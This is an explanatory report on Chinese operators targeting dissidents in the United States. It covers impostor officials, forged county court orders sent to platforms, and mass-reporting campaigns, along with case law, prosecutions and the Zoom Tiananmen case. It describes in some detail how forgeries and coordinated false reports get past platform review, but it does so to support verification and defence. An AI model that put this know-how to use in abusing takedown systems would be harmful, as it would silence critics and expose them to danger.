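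In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Whistleblower who exposed Uyghur camps granted asylum* (2026), Seth Stern, its head of advocacy, called Guan's asylum ruling evidence that "public pressure still works". But most asylum seekers do not have journalists and members of Congress asking about them. The courts have since offered some broader protection against plans like the one to send Guan to Uganda. In September 2026 a federal appeals court left in place an order requiring that deportees receive notice and a chance to object before removal to a third country where they may face persecution or torture, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Backs Notice Requirement For 3rd-Country Removals*.

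Guan's case shows that someone who has exposed abuses in China can still be detained in the United States over something else, such as how they entered the country. It does not show that the United States punishes people for criticising China. Someone posing as an immigration officer can therefore be wrong about the law on speech and still frighten a dissident who has another reason to avoid the authorities.

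### Impostors who want money

Most people who pose as officials want money, but their methods can closely resemble political intimidation. In April 2023, the FBI's *Criminals Pose as Chinese Authorities to Target US-based Chinese Community* warned of callers who claimed to be Chinese police or prosecutors, told victims they were suspects in financial crimes, and threatened them with arrest or violence if they did not pay. Some callers made their calls appear to come from the Ministry of Public Security or a Chinese consulate, and some produced realistic arrest warrants.

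According to the FBI, the criminals exploited publicity about Beijing's real efforts to harass people in the United States and force them to return to China, which made the fraud more believable. In the user's episode, by contrast, Chinese operators posed as Americans, and no demand for payment was reported. A demand for money suggests ordinary fraud, but its absence does not prove that a government is involved, because a swindler may ask for nothing on the first call.

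Operation "False Witness", one of the frauds in OpenAI's February report, used a more similar disguise. Scammers who were very probably in Cambodia posed as lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. They approached people who had lost money to fraud, offered to recover it, and charged fees in advance. OpenAI found fake bar association cards and a copy of the centre's website whose "file a complaint" button led to an account on the messaging app Telegram. Like the operators in the user's story, the scammers posed as a US agency, but they did so to make false offers of help rather than to intimidate people.

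In the autumn of 2025, the FBI warned police agencies about criminals who had robbed, kidnapped and sexually assaulted people while posing as ICE officers, and urged real officers to identify themselves clearly. Those criminals wanted victims to open a door or get into a car, whereas the user's operators apparently wanted the dissident to stop speaking, which they could achieve without physical contact.

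### Real officers who sell information

A foreign state can also get help from real American officers. In 2022, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn brought a case involving a serving immigration officer and an impostor, although the impostor did not claim to be an immigration officer.

On 16 November 2021 Matthew Ziburis, a former Florida prison officer, telephoned Arthur Liu in California and said he was from the US Olympic Committee. Liu had joined the 1989 democracy movement as a student and fled China after the crackdown. His teenage daughter Alysa, a figure skater, was preparing for the Winter Olympics in Beijing. Ziburis insisted that Liu fax copies of his and Alysa's passports for a travel "preparedness check", according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Weird, Twisting Tale of How China Spied on Alysa Liu* (2026), a republished WIRED article. Liu had never had such a request in years of dealing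 with sports bodies, and National Review reported that he sensed "something fishy".

A private investigator who had once worked for one of the plotters had gone to the authorities, and the FBI was already watching. Agents called Liu to warn him that Ziburis was on his way to the house.

Ziburis's request resembles the second version of section 912, since he demanded documents while pretending to be someone else. But the Olympic Committee is not a federal agency, so he was not posing as a federal officer. Section 912 is not among the charges listed on the first page of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment*. Prosecutors relied on other laws, including those on foreign agents and harassment.

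The officers' part in the scheme was to supply information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Individuals Indicted for Crimes Related to Transnational Repression Scheme*, a co-conspirator hired Derrick Taylor, a retired DHS agent working as a private investigator, to find personal details of several Chinese dissidents. Taylor passed the request to two serving officers, one of them Craig Miller, an ICE deportation officer in Minneapolis. They took passport details, photographs, flight records and immigration records from a restricted database. Miller told the FBI that Taylor had given him a gift card in return, and during the interview Miller deleted his text messages with Taylor.

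| Defendant | Alleged role | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Ziburis | Watched dissidents and posed as an Olympic official | Pleaded guilty in December 2022 |
| Frank Liu (not Arthur) | Passed on orders and money from New York | Maintains his innocence, awaiting trial |
| Qiang Sun | Directed the others from China | At large |
| Craig Miller | Searched the database | Pleaded guilty to obstruction in late 2022, no longer at DHS |
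| Derrick Taylor | Obtained the records from officers | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |

Prosecutors charged Miller and Taylor with obstructing the investigation, not with working for China. The department's account does not show that either man knew where the records would end up. The trial has been slow to start partly because it may involve classified material.

This case is much better documented than the user's story. It shows that people working for Beijing have used false identities against Chinese dissidents in America, but not that anyone posed as an immigration officer. It also reveals a weakness that such an impostor could use, because a caller who knows someone's flight history and immigration file will sound official. OpenAI does not report that the operators had such records.

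### How to check a supposed official

A caller's number does not prove who is calling, because callers can display a false one. A caller's knowledge of personal details is also weak evidence of identity, as the database searches in the Liu case show. The safest response to an unexpected call or message is to end the conversation without giving out information or money, then contact the agency through a number or website found independently. A link or number that the caller supplies may lead back to the caller, as happened with the false complaint centre. Someone who is afraid to contact the agency can ask an immigration lawyer to do it.

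The person can also check the claim itself. To deport someone, the government normally has to issue a written notice that states the alleged conduct and the law that applies. The person or a lawyer can ask the immigration court whether a case exists. An officer who says that a post broke the law but cannot name the law or produce a document deserves suspicion. These checks are not conclusive, because the State Department can revoke a visa without warning and a real case may not yet be in the court's records.

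An in-person visit calls for more caution, because the visitors may be real officers and resisting them is dangerous. A person can stay calm, ask for the visitors' names, agency and identification, and ask to call a lawyer. If the visitors refuse to identify themselves or seem threatening, the local police may be able to find out who they are.

Anyone who suspects that a foreign government is behind the contact can report it to the nearest FBI field office. A report is more useful if it includes the phone number, the messages and the exact words used. The FBI gives the same advice about reporting to people contacted by someone claiming to be Chinese police, since foreign officers may carry out law enforcement work in the United States only in coordination with federal authorities. The FBI also has a web page for victims of transnational repression.

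## Forged court documents sent to a social media platform

In the other American episode, according to the security official's unconfirmed account, operators tried to deceive a social media platform by presenting it with forged US county court documents. The official saw potential in the attempt but said the operators did not follow through.

The operators had already presented the documents, so any step they didn't complete came later. Perhaps the platform asked for more information and they gave up, or perhaps it never replied. The forgery was most likely a court order, because large platforms have procedures for removing content when they receive one. OpenAI refers to "documents", which could mean other court papers, but most of those would have been of little use here. A complaint, for example, contains only one side's accusations.

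The official had some reason to think a forged court document might work. Google disclosed in November 2012 that it had begun to receive fake court orders, according to The Next Web's *Don't like what you see when you Google yourself?* (2012). Most of the forgers discovered since then wanted to hide bad reviews or embarrassing news stories, and a few succeeded, at least for a while.

### How a court order leads to a takedown

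A court order is a written ruling or command from a judge. The court's clerk files it under a case number and enters it on the docket, the running record of the case. In a typical dispute over a post, the person it describes sues the writer for defamation. If the judge agrees that the post is false and damaging, he or she may issue an injunction, an order to take it down. A writer who never responds can lose by default, without anyone having argued the writer's side.

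The winner can then send the order to the company that hosts the post or links to it. Google describes its procedure in *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders*. The sender uploads the order through a web form, lists the web address of each page, quotes the unlawful text and points to the part of the order that requires its removal. Google accepts only orders signed by a judge. It may voluntarily remove the material if the order identifies specific web addresses and indicates that the content breaks the law.

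Reviewers can also accept part of a request. In an Australian example from Google's transparency report, a law firm sent Google 15 court orders about copyright and asked it to remove 104 web addresses from search results. Google removed 79 and asked the firm for more information about the rest.

A successful forgery is more damaging on a social media platform than on a search engine. The platform hosts the post, so it can delete the post, hide it in one country or suspend the account. When Google drops a page from its search results, the page becomes much harder to find but stays online.

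### Why platforms honour orders that do not bind them

An injunction against the writer of a post does not normally bind the platform. American courts can generally enforce an injunction only against the people in the lawsuit, those who act for them, and those who deliberately help them evade it. In a 2017 court brief, Google argued that a company does not help a user evade an order merely by leaving the user's post online. It cited *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), in which a federal appeals court declined to enforce an injunction against a website that had left a user's posts online.

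Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms a second defence. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else wrote. The leading case on court-ordered removals is *Hassell v. Bird*. Dawn Hassell, a lawyer, sued Ava Bird over a hostile review on Yelp and won by default. The trial court ordered Yelp to remove the review, although Hassell had not sued Yelp. In 2018, the lead opinion in the California Supreme Court concluded that Section 230 barred this order because it treated Yelp as a publisher.

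Levy explains in *California Supreme Court Reverses Order Compelling Yelp to Comply* that the vote was four to three. Only three justices signed the lead opinion. Justice Leondra Kruger cast the fourth vote. She would have ruled for Yelp because it had no chance to defend itself, but she agreed that Section 230 also barred the order. In *California Supreme Court Affirms Broad Section 230* (2018), Davis Wright Tremaine, the law firm that represented Yelp, counts her vote as part of a majority on Section 230.

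Many companies still remove material after seeing an order addressed to someone else. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has studied these orders, gives several reasons in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*: users presumably prefer true information, the person defamed gets some relief, and the company shows respect for the court. A platform also cannot hold a trial to find out whether a restaurant poisoned a customer, so a judge's ruling is usually the best evidence it will get. Google says in *What is a content removal request?* that it generally relies on courts to decide whether something is defamatory.

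Forgers exploit this deference. But because compliance is voluntary, a platform that doubts an order can ask questions or refuse. Volokh regards that freedom as the first line of defence against fraud. In his 2021 article he criticised a proposal in Congress to remove a platform's immunity for defamatory posts if it failed to act on a court order. Under that proposal, a platform would run a legal risk while it investigated a doubtful order.

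### Why county papers are harder to check

Federal courts share an online records system, PACER, where anyone with an account can look up a case for a small fee. No single system covers the courts of the more than 3,000 US counties. Some put whole case files online, some publish only the docket, and others require a phone call or a visit. A reviewer in California may also not know what an order from a small county in another state normally looks like.

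In 2016 someone sent Google what appeared to be a default judgment from Miami-Dade County, Florida, declaring that Celia Ampel, a business reporter, had defamed a company called MergeworthRX in an article. Google removed the article from its search results. But the company had never sued Ampel, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Miami-Dade's records are online, so a few minutes' search would have exposed the forgery.

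Orders in sealed cases are harder to verify. Courts often seal or destroy the files when they clear someone's criminal record, and a clerk may then be able to say only that a file is sealed. Volokh proposes that courts issuing orders to clear criminal records offer a way to confirm that a copy matches the original. Defamation cases are rarely sealed, so a platform should be suspicious of a libel order that nobody can look up.

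### Volokh's count and the Lumen database

Volokh learned of a few falsified orders in the summer of 2016 and wanted to know how common they were. He turned to Lumen, a Harvard-based database of removal requests. Google and other companies send it copies of the requests they receive, including court orders. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* describes how he used case numbers from orders in Lumen to find the court files. He told the school that without Lumen he would not have known most of the cases existed.

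Volokh (2021) examined American libel orders that people had submitted to Google between 2012 and mid-October 2016. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, published in the *Utah Law Review*, he wrote that the "sheer magnitude and brazenness" of the schemes had surprised him.

| Type of order | Number found |
|---|---|
| Seemingly legitimate | About 700 |
| Apparently forged | Over 90 |
| Possible fake defendant | Over 30 |
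| Real defendant who apparently had not written the post | Probably over 30 |
| Aimed at government documents or news articles the defendant had not written | About 10 |
| No real attempt to find the defendant | About 60 |

On these figures, more than a fifth of the orders were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious, and about a tenth were forgeries. Both shares are rough. The forgery count is slightly inflated because it includes some later orders and some sent to other companies, but some of the 700 orders may involve frauds too subtle for Volokh to detect. The figures are ten years old and cover only defamation, so they cannot show how common forgery is on social media today.

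They also count all attempts, including those that failed. Volokh thinks Google spotted and ignored most of the forgeries, and that only a few, like the MergeworthRX judgment, got through. This makes the Chinese official's assessment believable but unimpressive, since a forger who sends enough orders may eventually find a careless reviewer, even though a single forged order would probably fail.

Lumen held about 11 million notices when Harvard Law School described Volokh's research, and about 43 million by mid-2025, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. For a court order, Google gives Lumen the sender's name, the reported web addresses, the country, the date and the sender's explanation. A link to the notice may appear at the bottom of the search results, so readers can learn that something is missing and who asked for its removal.

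The Lumen database stores requests without verifying them, so forged orders remain alongside real ones until somebody checks. It also relies on companies to contribute voluntarily. If the platform in the user's story shares its orders with Lumen, a copy of the forgery could still be there. A researcher could look for county court orders aimed at Chinese dissidents and compare them with court records. Nobody has reported finding a match, and a failed search would be weak evidence that no forgery existed, because the platform may not share its orders.

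### Three similar frauds

A genuine court order can also be obtained by fraud, which a docket search does not expose because the order is on the docket. In the fake-defendant cases that Volokh found, a reputation company appeared to have sued a person who did not exist, then filed an answer in which the "defendant" admitted everything and agreed to an injunction. Judges usually welcome a settlement, and they had no reason to suspect that one party had invented the other. Google attached an example to its 2017 brief, an order that a federal court had issued and later withdrawn. The same year, in a case that Lumen followed, the Texas attorney general sued Solvera, a California company, for allegedly building a business on deceptive court orders.

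A person can send a platform a false copyright notice without involving a court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an online service can lose its protection from copyright lawsuits if it ignores a valid notice about material its users have posted. Section 230 does not protect the service from these lawsuits because it excludes intellectual property claims. A private person's copyright complaint can therefore put more legal pressure on a platform than a judge's ruling that a user's post is defamatory.

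Volokh himself became a target of this fraud when someone claiming to own the copyright in his article about takedown fraud told Google that the law review's copy was an unauthorised version of the one on Volokh's own website. Google did not remove it. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that abuse of the copyright system continued in the second half of 2025, and warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit it. A user who contests a notice must, under the DMCA, give a name and address, which the platform passes to the complainant, so an anonymous dissident might prefer to lose the post.

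People who forge police demands usually want to learn who runs an account. Platforms hold email addresses, telephone numbers and login records, and they give some of these to police who make valid legal requests. Reddit announced that it had caught and rejected 26 fraudulent requests made in the name of governments or police agencies. Fifteen were requests to remove content and 11 were for information about users. Reddit reported them to the real authorities.

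Some forgers pretend that a life is at risk, because companies can release data in an emergency without waiting for a court. In one reporting period, Reddit rejected nine fake emergency requests and 11 other fraudulent ones, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit says U.S. top requester of user account data*. These counts include only the forgeries Reddit noticed. For a dissident with relatives in China, a forged data demand could do far more harm than a forged takedown order, because disclosing someone's identity, unlike deleting a post, can't be undone. OpenAI does not report that the operators sent forged data demands.

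Large companies receive so many real demands that fake ones can go unnoticed. Meta received 81,064 requests for user data from US authorities in the first half of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Of these, 77.3 per cent came with orders forbidding Meta to tell the user. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, says in its *Government Requests and Intellectual Property Takedown Notices* for the second half of 2025 that it confirms a request is valid before handing over account records.

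Forgers have also used the names of officials who are not judges. Gun-rights groups sued New Jersey's attorney general over a letter demanding that Cloudflare, an internet services company, stop serving their website. The letter turned out to be forged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Forged Purported N.J. Attorney General Takedown Demand, in 3-D Printed Gun Case*, so the groups had blamed the wrong party. A Chinese dissident who lost an account to a forged county court order might likewise blame an American court instead of the Chinese government.

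### Which forgery laws apply

The main federal law on forged court papers, Section 505 of Title 18 (*Seals of courts; signatures of judges or court officers*), makes it a crime to forge the seal of "any court of the United States, or of any Territory thereof", or the signature of one of its judges or officers. It covers federal and territorial courts but not county courts. The maximum prison sentence is five years.

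Every state punishes forgery, but the laws differ on intent. Many require an intent to defraud, while some also cover an intent to deceive or injure, which more clearly fits an attempt to silence a critic.

| Law | Federal court papers | County court papers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 505 | Covers forged signatures and seals | Does not apply |
| State forgery laws | May apply | Main route |
| Federal wire fraud law | Applies if the forger seeks money or property | Applies if the forger seeks money or property |

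Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Federal prosecutors used it against Matthew Elstein, a California lawyer who told clients he had won their cases and gave them sham court documents, some with judges' forged signatures. He was sentenced to 37 months in prison, according to *Former Lawyer Sentenced to More than 3 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. The law would be hard to apply to operators who only wanted a post or account removed.

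A person can break section 505 by forging a judge's signature to make a document look authentic, whether or not anyone believes it, and state forgery laws generally work the same way. If the operators behind the Chinese attempt made a false county order and sent it to a platform to deceive its staff, they may have committed forgery even though they never got the takedown.

### What happened to the forgers

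Michael Arnstein, who ran a jewellery business in New York, is the best documented of those caught. Between 2014 and 2017, he and others forged a federal judge's signature on more than ten court orders and sent them to Google to hide bad reviews. In October 2018, a judge sentenced him to nine months in prison and fined him $20,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wrote in *Manhattan Businessman Sentenced To Nine Months In Prison* that the forgeries "may have worked in the short term".

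A Los Angeles case is closer to the user's story because it involved a county court. Prosecutors charged Steve Farzam, a hotel executive, with counterfeiting the seal of the Los Angeles County Superior Court after Google received an allegedly forged order. Berkman Klein Center's *Hotelier and lawyers try using allegedly false court order* (2019) credits Lumen with helping to bring about the charge.

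The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* describes two earlier convictions. Don Lichterman, who ran small music labels, had forged an order to send to WordPress, which hosted a blog that criticised him. Garner Ted Aukerman was convicted of contempt of court after a judge found him responsible for a fraudulent order. After writing about the Aukerman case, Volokh came across what looked like another court ruling, ordering the removal of his own article. He describes the apparent ruling in *What seems like a court's 'judgement entry'*.

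These cases are few compared with the more than 90 apparent forgeries, although one person can be responsible for several. Federal prosecutions remain rare. TRAC's *Seals of courts; signatures of judges or court officers* lists two under section 505 in fiscal year 2026. Sentences can still be substantial. *Hollidaysburg Lawyer Sentenced to Prison for Forging U.S. District Judge's Signature* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania, reports that a Pennsylvania lawyer received 15 months in prison in November 2025 for twice forging a federal judge's signature. All of these people lived where American police could find them.

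### What the checks cost

Volokh advises anyone who receives an order to look for it in the court's records and, where possible, to ask the author of the post about it, two checks that expose different kinds of fraud.

| Fraud | Checking with the court | Asking the account holder |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Usually exposes it | Often exposes it |
| Genuine order won by deception | Usually misses it | Often exposes it |
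| False copyright notice | No court to ask | Often exposes it |
| Forged police demand | Often no public record | The law may forbid it |

The platform should look up the court's phone number itself, just as someone checking on a supposed immigration officer should. If the records are not online, a call to the clerk may take a day or two. Asking the account holder takes longer, and some never answer, but it is especially useful to dissidents. They can say at once if they have never visited the county where they supposedly lost a lawsuit, and they need not reveal where they live because the message goes through the platform.

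Some companies do not notify users before removing a post. When a government demand leads Automattic to block material in one country, the company tells affected users which country and authority were involved, according to its *Government Information Requests*. Users notified after a removal can still object, but the post is unavailable meanwhile. If the post is about an ongoing protest, removing it for even a week may be enough for the operators to achieve their aim.

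This caution also harms people with genuine orders. Techdirt's *CEO Gets Nine Months In Prison For Forging Court Documents* (2018) reports that Arnstein complained in an email that he had spent $100,000 and two years on a real order when he could have "just used photoshop". The Daily Beast's *Jeweler Forged Judge's Signature to Force Google to Kill Negative Reviews* reports that he also wrote that Google had refused to honour a valid order. Arnstein is not a neutral witness, but an honest business owner could have the same complaint.

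Adam Holland, Lumen's project manager, told Harvard Law School that companies which can no longer trust court orders must stop honouring them, spend much more on checking them, or accept more mistakes. Checking seems best for defamation cases. After months or years in court, a two-day delay for checking is a small burden, far smaller than the harm a forged order can do to someone who never had a hearing. Delay is more harmful when a post contains a home address or an intimate photograph, because each hour online can do damage. However, a platform can often remove such material under its own rules, without waiting to authenticate an order.

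A platform can publish requests after deciding on them, so publication causes no delay. It can harm honest claimants, however, because a public notice can draw attention to statements that a judge found defamatory. It also helps the victim of a forgery only after the platform has removed the post, and only if someone compares the published order with the court's records.

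## Mass reporting of critics' accounts

The user also described mass reporting, in which operators filed complaints against critics through platforms' ordinary reporting tools. The user said the targets included Hui Bo and a pro-Taiwan account, and that operators sometimes attached fabricated evidence.

A post can draw many complaints without any abuse of the reporting system. Hundreds of strangers may report a death threat because they saw it and were alarmed. But in a mass-reporting campaign, one person chooses the target and the others follow, so a thousand complaints may reflect a single decision. Coordinated complaints can also be honest, since the friends of someone who receives a threat may agree to report it together.

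| | Accurate complaints | False complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Strangers report a death threat | Readers mistake a joke for a threat |
| Coordinated | The victim's friends report the threat | Operators accuse a critic of an invented offence |

### From report to penalty

Platforms differ, but most handle reports in roughly five stages:

1. A report puts the post or account in a queue.
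2. Software scores it, estimating how urgent it is and how likely it is to break a rule. In clear cases the software may act alone.
3. A person reviews some of the rest.
4. The platform decides on a penalty, such as removing the post, showing it to fewer people, or suspending the account.
5. The account holder can appeal.

Reddit's system is unusually easy to observe because volunteers run much of it. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes how user reports and alerts from AutoModerator, a pattern-matching tool, go into a single queue, where a community's moderators decide what to remove. Moderators of large communities can't read everything, so they depend on reports to find problems. A user interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people report content, thought platforms in general had little choice but to hand this work to their users.

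A large number of reports can move a post up the review queue, push its automated score past the threshold for automatic action, or make a hurried reviewer assume that so many people must be right. Platforms rarely publish how much weight they give to the number of reports. According to OpenAI, the user's prompts focused on the automated stage and detailed ways to trigger automatic penalties on different platforms.

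### Why four reports may be worth nothing

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 5 per cent of reported posts break a rule, so the odds that a given one does are 1 to 19 before anyone counts the complaints, and that each independent report triples those odds.

| Independent reports counted | Odds that the post breaks a rule | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 3 to 19 | About 14% |
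| Two | 9 to 19 | About 32% |
| Three | 27 to 19 | About 59% |
| Four | 81 to 19 | 81% |

Now suppose that one group sent all four reports and would have complained about this person whatever the person posted. The reports then provide no evidence about the post, and the chance is still 5 per cent. If one member of the group honestly judged the post and three others copied the complaint, the four reports count as only one, and the chance is about 14 per cent.

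A system that treats the group's reports as independent will make many more mistakes than it predicts. If it removes 100 posts that each drew four such reports, it will predict 19 wrongful removals, but 95 will be wrongful. With ten reports per post, its estimate of the chance that a removal is correct would pass 99.9 per cent, while the true chance would still be 5 per cent.

A reviewer who reads the post can avoid being misled by the number of people complaining about it, because the post itself is much better evidence. But the operators' alleged campaign against Hui also included a way to make his posts look bad.

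### The campaign against Hui Bo

According to the user, the operators wanted X's automated systems to downgrade Hui's account. They posted abusive replies to his tweets and provoked him into arguing back. They then filed thousands of reports claiming that his replies broke X's rules. The user claimed that X restricted the account as a result.

The provocation could have made some of these complaints accurate. After days of insults, a critic may write a reply that breaks a rule against abuse. A reviewer who saw only that reply would have a reason to punish him and might not realize he had been baited. Nobody has published the replies that the operators supposedly reported, so we can't tell whether any of them broke a rule.

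On 29 November 2025, OpenAI's investigators found a warning screen over Hui's account on X. They could click through it and see his profile, so X had restricted the account without suspending it. The account was still active the next day.

OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone had sent the reports. The restriction on Hui's account fits the result the user claimed, but it is weak evidence that mass reporting caused it. X has used warning screens for several reasons, including unusual activity and sensitive material. Readers acting in good faith might also have complained about Hui's replies. Anyone who opened his page could see the restriction, so the user could have noticed it and claimed credit for it.

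Some evidence supports the user's version. OpenAI found copies of Hui's account on X, which suggests that somebody was working against him, and the user was right about the Takaichi hashtag. It seems more likely than not that operators filed at least some false reports against Hui. It is much less certain that those reports caused the restriction, and only X's own records could show whether they did.

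X's rules have long prohibited using its service to suppress information artificially, including with fake accounts. The campaign the user described would break those rules even if some of Hui's replies did too. A restriction on X is also serious for a Chinese critic because the platform is, according to The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a "fragile refuge" where Chinese speakers inside and outside China can discuss politics beyond the direct reach of Beijing's censors.

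### A pro-Taiwan account and the fake screenshots

Another of the user's updates described a campaign against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. The user claimed that operators had used over 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about it, send its owner terrorist images in direct messages, and file false reports. OpenAI does not say that it found the comments, which would have been public. Outsiders could not have seen the messages or the reports.

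The account was still active on 30 November 2025, so any attempt to get it removed had not yet succeeded. OpenAI does not explain the terrorist images, which may have been meant only to frighten the owner.

The user once suggested that operators had supported some false reports with AI-generated "screenshots" of "evidence". OpenAI does not say who the target was, what the images showed or which platform received them, so the screenshots cannot be reliably linked to either Hui or @xu96175836.

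A fake screenshot of a public post should not fool a careful platform, which can compare it with its own copy of the post. A fake screenshot is more dangerous when the platform has nothing to compare it with, as with a live video call or a conversation on another service. Genuine screenshots can also mislead. In the best documented earlier case, people allegedly staged an offence and then sent in genuine pictures of it.

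### Zoom and the Tiananmen anniversary

In September 2019 China blocked the video-calling service Zoom without warning. To restore its service, Zoom agreed to name a contact for Chinese law enforcement and chose Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, an employee in China. He handled Chinese requests to end meetings, close accounts and hand over data, according to Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020). Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* reported that Zoom had confirmed it was the company US prosecutors identify only as "Company-1".

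By the spring of 2020 Jin had lost direct access to data on American servers and needed colleagues in the United States to act for him. When he pressed them on 3 June, a senior company lawyer replied that Zoom could not apply Chinese law to other countries. But a breach of Zoom's own terms of service would give his colleagues a reason to close a meeting anywhere.

Prosecutors allege that Jin and others invented such breaches to shut down online commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The details come from an FBI agent's sworn statement in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, and no court has tested them.

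On 3 June 2020, former leaders of the 1989 protests held an online commemoration. Conspirators set up email accounts that morning, including one in the name of a democracy activist in Japan who did not attend. They sent complaints alleging child abuse and incitement to violence. The first complaints named the wrong host because the organisers had switched accounts at short notice. At 8:13 a.m. New York time, Jin asked colleagues to suspend the new host. The first complaint about that host arrived at 8:14, and a colleague ended the meeting at 8:16.

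The next day the conspirators joined another commemoration under false names, some with the Islamic State flag in their profile pictures. They then took screenshots of these pictures and used them to report the meeting for promoting terrorism.

Within about 20 minutes, 14 complaints from 10 apparent senders reached Jin's work address. Zoom had not published the address, but Chinese officials had it. Jin sent colleagues one of the screenshots, and an employee in the United States agreed to end the meeting and close the account hosting it. The FBI later watched a video of the meeting and found that the only violence discussed was the Chinese army's attack on the protesters.

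The complaints repeated the same phrases and spelling mistakes, came from some of the same internet addresses, and often gave the year as 2019. They were all in English, although the meetings were in Chinese. Shortly before the complaints arrived, Jin told his subordinates that there were "friendlies" in the meeting and that the police network security bureau was "working overtime".

Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that the scheme was so flawed that Zoom's American staff would have noticed if they had wanted to. It also noted that Jin had suggested to a US employee that they isolate one account for 24 hours and make it look like a technical fault. The criticism seems fair, because Zoom shut the first version of the 4 June meeting before the 14 complaints arrived. According to the FBI agent, the company's lawyer feared that China would block the service again and approved that closure after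 Jin requested it. Some of the closures therefore resulted from commercial pressure rather than the false reports.

### Counting the closures and the charges

The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* says that Jin and others ended at least four commemorations. Zoom initially gave a lower count, saying in a June 2020 statement quoted in Marketplace's *Critics say Zoom is exporting Chinese censorship* (2020) that it had ended three of four meetings and suspended or terminated three host accounts, which it had since restored. Zoom revised the statement that December after learning more.

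The three accounts belonged to the dissident group Humanitarian China, the Hong Kong activist Lee Cheuk-yan and Wang Dan, according to Fortune's *Zoom's censorship stumble is a familiar narrative for tech* (2020). Wang is also one of the dissidents named in the ChatGPT user's status reports.

In December 2020 prosecutors charged Jin, whom Zoom had already dismissed, with conspiring to harass people across state or national borders and to misuse other people's identities. He faces up to ten years in prison. In April 2023 prosecutors added nine defendants, including six MPS officers and two officials of China's internet regulator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged with Directing Employee*. All ten were at large when the new charges became public.

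If the allegations are true, MPS officers worked with people who used fabricated reports to silence critics in the United States more than five years before OpenAI published its findings. That makes the ChatGPT user's claims about false reports easier to believe, but it is much weaker evidence that mass reporting works. Jin needed only 14 complaints on 4 June because he could take them directly to people who could end a meeting, and OpenAI does not report that the operators had anyone inside X.

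Zoom now requires its US legal department to approve any response to a government request, and it has restricted what employees in China can access. These changes make it harder for another employee to do what Jin allegedly did. They would be less effective against a government that sends complaints in the names of ordinary users, because nobody at Zoom would know the complaints came from a government.

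### Reporting networks in Pakistan and Vietnam

Other mass-reporting campaigns have depended on volunteers. In *Reporting for Duty*, Grossman, Ewald and colleagues (2020) studied a network in Pakistan that Facebook had just removed, including 453 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts. Its leaders circulated lists of up to 80 profiles for followers to report. The targets included critics of Islam, Pakistan's government and its army, and members of the Ahmadi religious minority. Some groups told members to keep at least two fake accounts for reporting, and some members used software to report faster. Members seem to have acted out of patriotism and religious feeling, since the researchers found no sign of any other reward.

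Facebook said most of the network took part in coordinated reporting, according to Dawn's *Facebook removes network of accounts, pages ‘operated from Pakistan’*. Its leaders often boasted of bringing down accounts. Grossman and colleagues found 208 targeted accounts that were no longer online, but could not tell whether the reports were the reason. Some of the accounts had deliberately insulting fake names, which broke Facebook's rules anyway. The accounts of two better-known targets, the human rights activist Mohammad Jibran Nasir and an Ahmadi association, were still online.

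The uncertainty is the same as in Hui's case. Outsiders can see that someone asked for an account's removal and that the account later disappeared, but only the platform knows why. People who run these campaigns have an incentive to count each disappearance as a success.

ChatGPT users have also tried to write false complaints. OpenAI's *Tort Report* (2024) describes a few accounts, operating mainly in Vietnamese, that produced short complaints about independent Vietnamese media on Facebook and YouTube. They worked from titles and descriptions instead of the videos, so the complaints usually alleged a violation without saying what it was. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had filed them. Every targeted post it found was still online.

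OpenAI compared this with activity that Meta described in December 2021. Meta had removed a network in Vietnam whose members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints about government critics. Some members impersonated their targets and then reported the real accounts as fake. OpenAI does not report that anyone used the copies of Hui's account in this way.

In June 2026 OpenAI described a work report from a more recent Chinese operation, in which operators discussed Facebook's reporting mechanisms, groups, advertising and other features as ways to build influence. OpenAI found that the operators had sought insults against Teacher Li, but it does not describe any false reports.

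### Telling a campaign from a crowd

Researchers knew about false reporting on Twitter (now X) at least a decade before the user's claims. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) examined complaints sent to an outside group that helped people report harassment. It describes a "false flagger", who exploits the difficulty of judging harassment to silence someone. False reports tended to rely on stereotyped language and simplistic stories, which could help a reviewer recognise them.

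Another approach is to check how often each person's reports are correct. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) did this for Yahoo Answers, a website where users answered each other's questions and human inspectors checked reports of abuse. The number of reports a user made correlated closely with the number inspectors upheld, so most people seemed to be reporting honestly.

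That finding is reassuring about ordinary users, but it is weak evidence about a state campaign. A few hundred dishonest reporters could do great harm to one dissident without much affecting the average for a whole website. A website also cannot use past accuracy to judge an account that has never reported anything. The Zoom complaints came from ten apparent senders, an average of 1.4 complaints each, so none had much of a record to judge.

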